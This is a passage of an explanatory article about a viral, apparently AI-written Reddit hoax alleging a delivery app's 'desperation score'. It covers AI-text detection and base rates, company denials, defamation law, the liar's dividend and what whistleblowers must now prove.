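A 2025 paper by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing are good at recognising AI text. Jabarian and Imas cite and accept this finding, but object that experts can't read the huge volume of text that may need checking. That is a problem for Reddit, but reporters had only one 586-word post to check. A newsroom could have shown it to several heavy users of LLMs, separately and without saying where it came from. None of the newsrooms described doing so.

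The finding doesn't extend to readers in general, as the unnoticed AI comments in the Zurich experiment on r/changemyview suggest.

Unlike detectors, experienced readers can also explain their judgement. Chakrabarty, for example, considers unnecessary phrases at the end of a sentence, such as "closing the door with a soft click", typical of AI fiction. But Chakrabarty was discussing a story that Pangram had already flagged. A reader who knows the verdict will find suspicious phrases more easily, and human writers use such phrases too.

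### What a flag means when most posts are human

The chance that a flagged post is AI-written depends on how common AI posts are, as well as on the detector. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are AI-written and a detector catches 95 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 900 human posts, that adds 9 false positives:

95 ÷ (95 + 9) = 91%

With a false positive rate of 10%, it wrongly flags 90 human posts:

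95 ÷ (95 + 90) = 51%

The detector catches the same 95 AI posts in both cases, but in the second, a flagged post is only slightly more likely to be AI-generated than human-written. The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of AI posts. The lowest share, 2.5%, is Sun, Zhang and colleagues' estimate for Reddit in October 2024.

| Share of posts that are AI-written | Chance a flag is right, 1% false positives | Chance a flag is right, 10% false positives |
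|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 71% | 20% |
| 10% | 91% | 51% |
| 50% | 99% | 90% |

A detector's false positive rate, the share of human texts it flags, is easy to confuse with the share of its flags that are wrong. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, VeryFinePrint (2026) cites Pangram's claim of one false positive in 10,000 and concludes that a flagged text has "only a one in ten thousand chance" of being human. If one post in 1,000 were AI-written, a million posts would include 1,000 AI-written ones. A detector with Pangram's claimed false positive rate that catches 95% of AI posts would flag 950 of them, along with about 100 of the 999,000 human posts, so nearly one flag in ten would be wrong. The mistake matters much less in the romance book community VeryFinePrint runs, which is struggling with large numbers of AI-written works.

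Once reporters knew that the poster had forged a badge and a document with AI, the post was far more likely than an average Reddit post to be AI-written. The bottom row of the table therefore fits this case better than the top row, although the 50% is only an illustration.

### Why counting the verdicts is a poor method

Five of the eight tools The Verge used classified the post as AI-generated, but this doesn't mean the chance that it was AI-generated is five in eight. A simple count gives ZeroGPT the same weight as Pangram, and a chatbot's answer the same weight as the result of a detector that researchers have tested on thousands of texts. Without the chatbots, the split is three to two, which is stronger evidence than the narrow margin suggests because the three include the two detectors with the best records.

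Counting how many detectors agree also assumes that their mistakes are independent. If three detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human posts, all three will flag one human post in a million when their mistakes are unrelated, but one in 100 when they are all wrong about the same posts.

Karr and colleagues found that Pangram and GPTZero both tended to give higher scores to abstracts with more long words and academic vocabulary. The two detectors' scores also rose and fell together fairly closely before the humanizer altered the texts. Two good detectors would be expected to agree to some extent, but some of this agreement could come from a shared weakness.

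Detectors do disagree, however. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared GPTZero with Pangram on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as human and half as AI. The two agreed on 882. Of the other 118, Pangram had labelled 108 as AI while GPTZero labelled them as human. Nobody knew who had written the articles, so the comparison can't show which detector was right. It does suggest that GPTZero flags text less readily than Pangram, which makes its verdict on the post more informative than another verdict from a detector that flags more freely.

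### How certain the AI authorship is

The poster very probably used an LLM to word the post. Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks all flagged it, and it was long enough for them to classify. The poster also wrote much worse English elsewhere and had already used AI to forge evidence. QuillBot's verdict is evidence against this, but not strong enough to outweigh the rest.

It is less certain that an LLM invented the allegations. The poster could have had an LLM write the whole confession from a one-line instruction, given it a list of accusations to include, or written a rough draft for it to polish. The detectors can't reliably distinguish between these possibilities, and nobody has published the poster's drafts or instructions.

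Reporters differed in how confident they were that AI had generated the post. The Verge called it "most likely" AI-generated, and Jones wrote "apparently". Shultz stated it as fact in a Hard Reset passage that Pixel Envy quotes. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because Shultz's Signal exchange with the poster didn't show how the post was written.

The detector results don't show whether the allegations were true, because people can use an LLM to write a true account or write a false one without it. Even if a detector had proved that a person wrote every word, the badge would still have been forged and there would still have been no evidence for the desperation score.

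Testing the post again with a newer detector might not settle its authorship. People were still arguing about Pangram's reliability in October 2026, when *Can one AI tell if another has written a novel?* (Pérez Colomé and Llaneras, 2026) covered a dispute over a prize-winning novel. Websites have also copied the post many times, often stating that AI wrote it. If a detector's training data included one of those copies, the detector could recognise the post without assessing the writing.

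## How the companies responded and what the hoax did to real complaints

DoorDash, Uber and Grubhub all denied that the post was about them. DoorDash said the most, although neither the post nor the forgeries named it. Uber, whose name was on both forgeries, replied in a few sentences. Restaurant Business mentions Grubhub's denial but doesn't quote it.

### The companies' statements

Tony Xu called a desperation score "an abomination" on X. The Independent's *DoorDash CEO forced to respond to viral hoax claim* quotes his response to the claim about priority delivery: "Why would you charge for faster delivery but not make it faster?" The post had already given a reason, which was that customers paid anyway.

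Xu also wrote that "if true, whoever is operating in this manner should be ashamed". This protected DoorDash but left open the possibility that a competitor was guilty, which is how Asbach read the denial in an article of 6 January. Andrew Macdonald of Uber, by contrast, suspected from the start that someone had made the story up.

On 3 January, DoorDash published a page titled "How DoorDash is Different", which answered the post in five points. The company also conceded that the post "raises real concerns about how workers are treated" and that it makes mistakes itself. The concession was sensible, since nobody could yet show that the evidence was forged, and a company that had paid to settle a case over tips would have looked foolish dismissing the subject. The title also turned the rebuttal into a kind of advertisement, presenting DoorDash as better than the unnamed company in the post.

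Uber spokesperson Noah Edwardsen told The Verge, "Not only are the claims fake, but they're also dead wrong", according to the copy on techyes. He was making two separate denials, and Uber needed both because a forged document can still describe something a company really does.

### Why DoorDash answered a post that didn't name it

Elizabeth Jarvis-Shean, DoorDash's chief corporate affairs officer, told Axios that the company responded because it wanted people discussing the industry or a platform like DoorDash to know the post wasn't about DoorDash. She said she would have responded the same way if she had known AI was involved, and compared the situation to a house fire, where the owner should reach for a hose before arguing about the cause.

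The timing supports her, because most of the upvotes came before reporters published their findings. If DoorDash had waited for proof of a hoax, most readers would have seen the accusation without an answer. PR Daily, a public relations trade publication, also said both companies were right to reply quickly, though it offered no evidence that the replies changed anyone's mind.

DoorDash wrote its page for AI chatbots as well as for customers and journalists, according to Axios. Someone who wonders whether DoorDash uses a desperation score may now ask a chatbot, which can search the web and summarise the results. Without a page from the company, the chatbot might find only the post, its copies and the articles that repeated it. The page also answers each allegation directly below it, which should make it easy for a chatbot to match a question to a reply.

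But the page is DoorDash's account of itself, and a chatbot that repeats its denial without attribution presents it as fact. The page also doesn't mention the forgeries, so a chatbot that relied on it alone could tell a user that DoorDash rejected the claims, but not that the poster had faked the evidence. Axios doesn't report whether the company tested what chatbots answered.

### Whether the denial spread the claim

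Xu's reply to a screenshot of the post showed the accusation to any of his followers who had missed it. It also helped tie DoorDash's name to the story, although commenters had been blaming the company before he replied. Fortune and The Independent mentioned DoorDash's chief executive in their headlines, and Business Insider called the poster "DoorDash Deep Throat".

Whether such a denial helps depends largely on how many people in its audience already know the accusation. Suppose it reaches a million people, of whom 700,000 have seen the post, and lowers belief among them from 30% to 20%, which makes 70,000 fewer believers. If 5% of the other 300,000 learn of the accusation from the denial and believe it, that adds 15,000. At these invented rates, the denial does more harm than good only when over two thirds of its audience is new to the story. A post with tens of millions of views had probably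 reached more than enough of the audience for a denial to help, but the same reply to a post with 200 upvotes would have been a mistake.

Even people who accept a correction may also keep the belief it was meant to remove. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a video of a fictional official admitting to a bribe or a fictional vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. The video was either a real recording of an actor or a deepfake, an AI-made imitation. Some participants first read a warning that the video was a deepfake, whether or not it was. The table shows the share who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

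| Video and warning | Bribe | Eating meat |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake, labelled as fake | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real, no warning | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real, wrongly labelled as fake | 65.8% | 78.9% |

The warnings worked, but around half of the people who read one still relied on the deepfake. In an earlier experiment with the bribe video, 52 participants said they believed the video was fake, but 28 of them still used it to conclude that the official was guilty.

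Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the fictional setting may explain some of this, because participants could treat the confession as part of the story, much as viewers judge a character in a film. Corrections could also be less effective in the Reddit case, because most readers saw the accusation first and the first denials came from companies with an obvious interest in denying it. The Independent wrote that the internet "still raged" about the post after it was exposed as a hoax, but gave no figures. Some of that anger may have been about real pay practices, which the exposure did not disprove.

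### Looking for measurable harm

DoorDash's share price shows no clear damage. AlphaQuery's *DoorDash, Inc. (DASH)* lists a closing price of $226.48 on 31 December, the last trading day before the post. On Monday 5 January, after a weekend of accusations, Xu sold some of his shares at an average of $230, according to InsiderTrades' *Insider Selling* (2026). That is about 1.6% higher, although an average sale price isn't a closing price.

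DoorDash shares fell 3.8% to $215.56 on Friday 9 January, although the Nasdaq index rose that day. Ground News' *DoorDash (DASH) stock slides 3.8%* (2026) notes that Uber and Instacart's parent company also ended lower, which suggests an industry-wide cause. The hoax is an unlikely cause because reporters had exposed it four days earlier.

A fall of that size was also fairly ordinary for DoorDash. AlphaQuery put the shares' volatility over the previous 150 days at 47.57% a year. Dividing by the square root of 252, roughly the number of trading days in a year, gives a typical daily movement:

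47.57% ÷ √252 ≈ 3.0%

Orders kept growing too. DoorDash reported 993 million for the third quarter of 2026, up 28% from a year earlier, according to Equibles' *DoorDash, Inc*. Some of that growth came from Deliveroo, a British delivery company that DoorDash bought in October 2025. A small loss of orders from the hoax would also be undetectable in the total. If lingering distrust had reduced orders by 0.5%, growth without the hoax would have been about 28.6%.

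No one seems to have documented how many customers joined the boycott that some users called for, or whether any drivers quit. Engadget judged that the post wasn't directly harming anyone, except perhaps companies that train AI on Reddit. That probably understates the harm, since reporters lost working hours and drivers who believed the post had a reason to change how they worked. There is no recorded case of this, but a driver who began refusing low offers to avoid a "High Desperation" tag could have earned less, since the drivers in the British Uber study who kept up their pay tended to accept slightly more offers.

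### What American law offers the companies

Shultz wrote that the poster hoped a journalist would publish a "libelous" story. In the United States, a company that sues for defamation must show that the defendant made a false statement of fact to other people, and that readers would reasonably understand the statement to be about the company. It must also show some degree of fault. If the court treats the company as a public figure, it must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was.

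The post named nobody, so a lawsuit over it would be difficult. A company can sue over a statement that identifies it indirectly, but the post's details would have fitted several delivery apps. DoorDash could point to the many commenters who guessed its name, but their guesses are weak evidence that the text itself identified the company. DoorDash's chief executive had also said publicly that the post wasn't about DoorDash, which would make it awkward for the company to argue that it was.

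Uber would have a better case over the AllocNet-T document, which named the company and accused it of exploiting drivers in distress. Sending a false statement to one reporter can be enough for a claim. But the reporters who described receiving the document exposed it as a forgery, so Uber might struggle to show much damage.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects Reddit from being sued as the publisher of its users' posts, and it generally protects people who merely repost someone else's words. It doesn't protect the original poster, or a news outlet that makes a false accusation in its own article. To sue the poster, a company could name an unknown defendant and ask a court to make Reddit hand over account records. Many courts first require evidence that the claim is serious, which protects genuine anonymous critics. The records might not identify a poster who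 used a throwaway email address and a library's internet connection.

None of the coverage mentions a lawsuit by any of the three companies. In California, where DoorDash and Uber have their headquarters, a company usually has one year to sue for defamation, so a claim over the original post would expire in early January 2027. A lawsuit would bring the desperation score back into the news, and a prankster probably couldn't pay meaningful damages.

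### What happened to the real complaints

People who sympathised with delivery workers disagreed about whether the hoax had hurt the workers. Pixel Envy argued that there was already enough evidence of exploitation without a doubtful Reddit post, and that believing such posts too readily "undermines the documented failures of these platforms". On this view, the industry's bad reputation was a reason for extra suspicion, because it made the story so easy to believe.

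Restaurant Business hoped the post was untrue but said the reaction had revealed "very real" unrest, and it blamed the secrecy of pay algorithms for encouraging rumours. Parmar was more hopeful and, in the Business Insider article that newscontroller copied, saw the post's popularity as a sign that people are not too jaded to care about exploited workers.

Both views can be right, because a hoax can draw attention to a problem without making complaints about it more credible. This one drew attention to delivery pay, but it gave workers nothing they could use in a complaint, and workers and officials had already won that month's reforms without the poster's help. California's AB 578 made it unlawful from 2026 for food delivery platforms to use tips to offset base pay, and requires them to itemise drivers' pay for each delivery, Pringle reported. New York's rule on tipping at checkout was also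 due that month.

The damage to credibility is harder to measure, but Parmar's own reporting contains a small example. When Business Insider asked DoorDash to comment for an article that discussed the New York tip settlement, a spokesperson said the settlement concerned an outdated pay model, but also pointed to the company's page about the Reddit hoax. DoorDash had made its rebuttal of an invented accusation part of its response to a real one. A driver who now complains that an app uses tips to hold down pay may be told that somebody made this up with AI, although DoorDash used tips this way until 2019.

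### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can more plausibly call a real recording or document fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper on evidence before the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who responds to a video of an unlawful order by saying that someone cloned the voice. The paper adds that the claim can be useful in a trial even if the judges eventually reject it.

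Companies can also try to dismiss evidence by claiming it might be fake. Tesla's lawyers argued that Elon Musk's past statements about the safety of self-driving cars might be deepfakes, so a court should not rely on them, according to *Liar's dividend* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

The evidence against the delivery companies in January really was forged, so their denials were not examples of the liar's dividend, in which someone benefits by dismissing real evidence as fake. Parmar is concerned that a powerful person could do this with an authentic leak in the future. A company could then cite the Uber Eats badge as a precedent.

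Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether the tactic works. In five experiments with 15,287 American adults, participants learned of a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive, then saw an invented response from that politician. In four of the experiments, the politician either stayed silent, said it was hard to know what was true amid so much misinformation, or blamed opponents for spreading it.

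Both false claims of misinformation reduced opposition to the politician when the scandal was reported in writing. In the first experiment, about 44% of participants opposed the politician if he or she stayed silent, compared with 32–34% after a claim of misinformation. When participants saw video of the same scandals, the claims gave no clear benefit in three of four tests. A later experiment asked a more precise question and found that the share who believed the politician had really made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%. The earlier experiments had found no clear change in belief, so some people may have viewed the politician more favorably for other reasons.

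The difference between text and video matters for whistleblowers because evidence from inside a company is often written. An engineer is more likely to have a planning document than a video of a manager explaining a pay algorithm. However, the experiments used short written accounts of politicians' statements, and a leaked document with checkable details might be harder to dismiss. Schiff and colleagues also collected their data in 2021 and 2022, before good AI video tools were widely available, so video may have since lost some of its advantage.

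Claiming that a story was faked did not clearly work better than simply denying it, though it did work better than apologizing. A company with something to hide may therefore do almost as well by saying the story is false as by blaming AI. In a further experiment, fact-checking could eliminate the benefit of such claims, which gives reporters a reason to keep investigating a genuine leak after the company has rejected it.

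General warnings about fakes can have a similar effect even when nobody is lying. In Clark and Lewandowsky's bribe experiment, some participants read only that deepfakes exist. They were no more likely than others to think the real video was fake, but their average rating of the official's guilt fell from 2.18 to 1.49 on a scale from −3 to +3. The researchers advise against such warnings for this reason. Macdonald's advice not to trust everything on the internet was a warning of this kind. It was correct about the post, but a company facing a true accusation could have used it just as well.

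### What real whistleblowers now have to prove

After the hoax, a careful reporter has good reason to ask an anonymous source for more than a badge and a document. Each extra proof puts a real insider at more risk. A name can leak, a colleague has to share the risk, and an original file may contain details that show who opened it. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the same trade-off for people who must rebut a claim that their evidence is a deepfake, and who may have to hand over location records or biometric data, "trading privacy for credibility".

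Signed records of where a file came from could make the problem worse for sources who can't use them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a probability, the doubt that remains about a genuine but unsigned recording. That doubt depends on how many other genuine recordings are unsigned.

For example, if 100 genuine recordings and 20 forgeries all lack signatures, an unsigned recording has a 20 ÷ 120 = 17% chance of being forged. If 80 of the genuine recordings then gain signatures, 20 genuine recordings and 20 forgeries remain unsigned. The chance that an unsigned recording is forged rises to 50%, although nobody has made more fakes. If a whistleblower left out a signature to hide the time and device, their recording would be among those still unsigned.

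Newsrooms could also demand too much proof. In the earlier example of forged reports, a newsroom that dropped every source without a colleague to back them up would lose 280 of the 400 real insiders.

People who want to remain anonymous even to the reporter face the strictest demands. A source can instead give the reporter a name in confidence, as Bitter and Newton asked the poster to do. The source has to trust the reporter, but the reporter can then check the source's employment without identifying the source to readers.

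A source can also offer a claim that outsiders can test. An engineer who knew of a real desperation score could explain which behaviour lowered a driver's offers. Reporters could ask 40 drivers in one area to work the same hours, with half accepting low offers and half refusing them, then compare what the app offered each group after two weeks. A large difference would be evidence that didn't depend on the source's identity, though it wouldn't show the company's motive.

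For some insiders, a regulator may be a better first contact than a newspaper or Reddit. A state attorney general can demand pay records and internal documents from the company, so the insider needs to supply only enough detail to justify an investigation. The company would also find it much harder to dismiss those documents as AI forgeries, because it would have handed them over itself.
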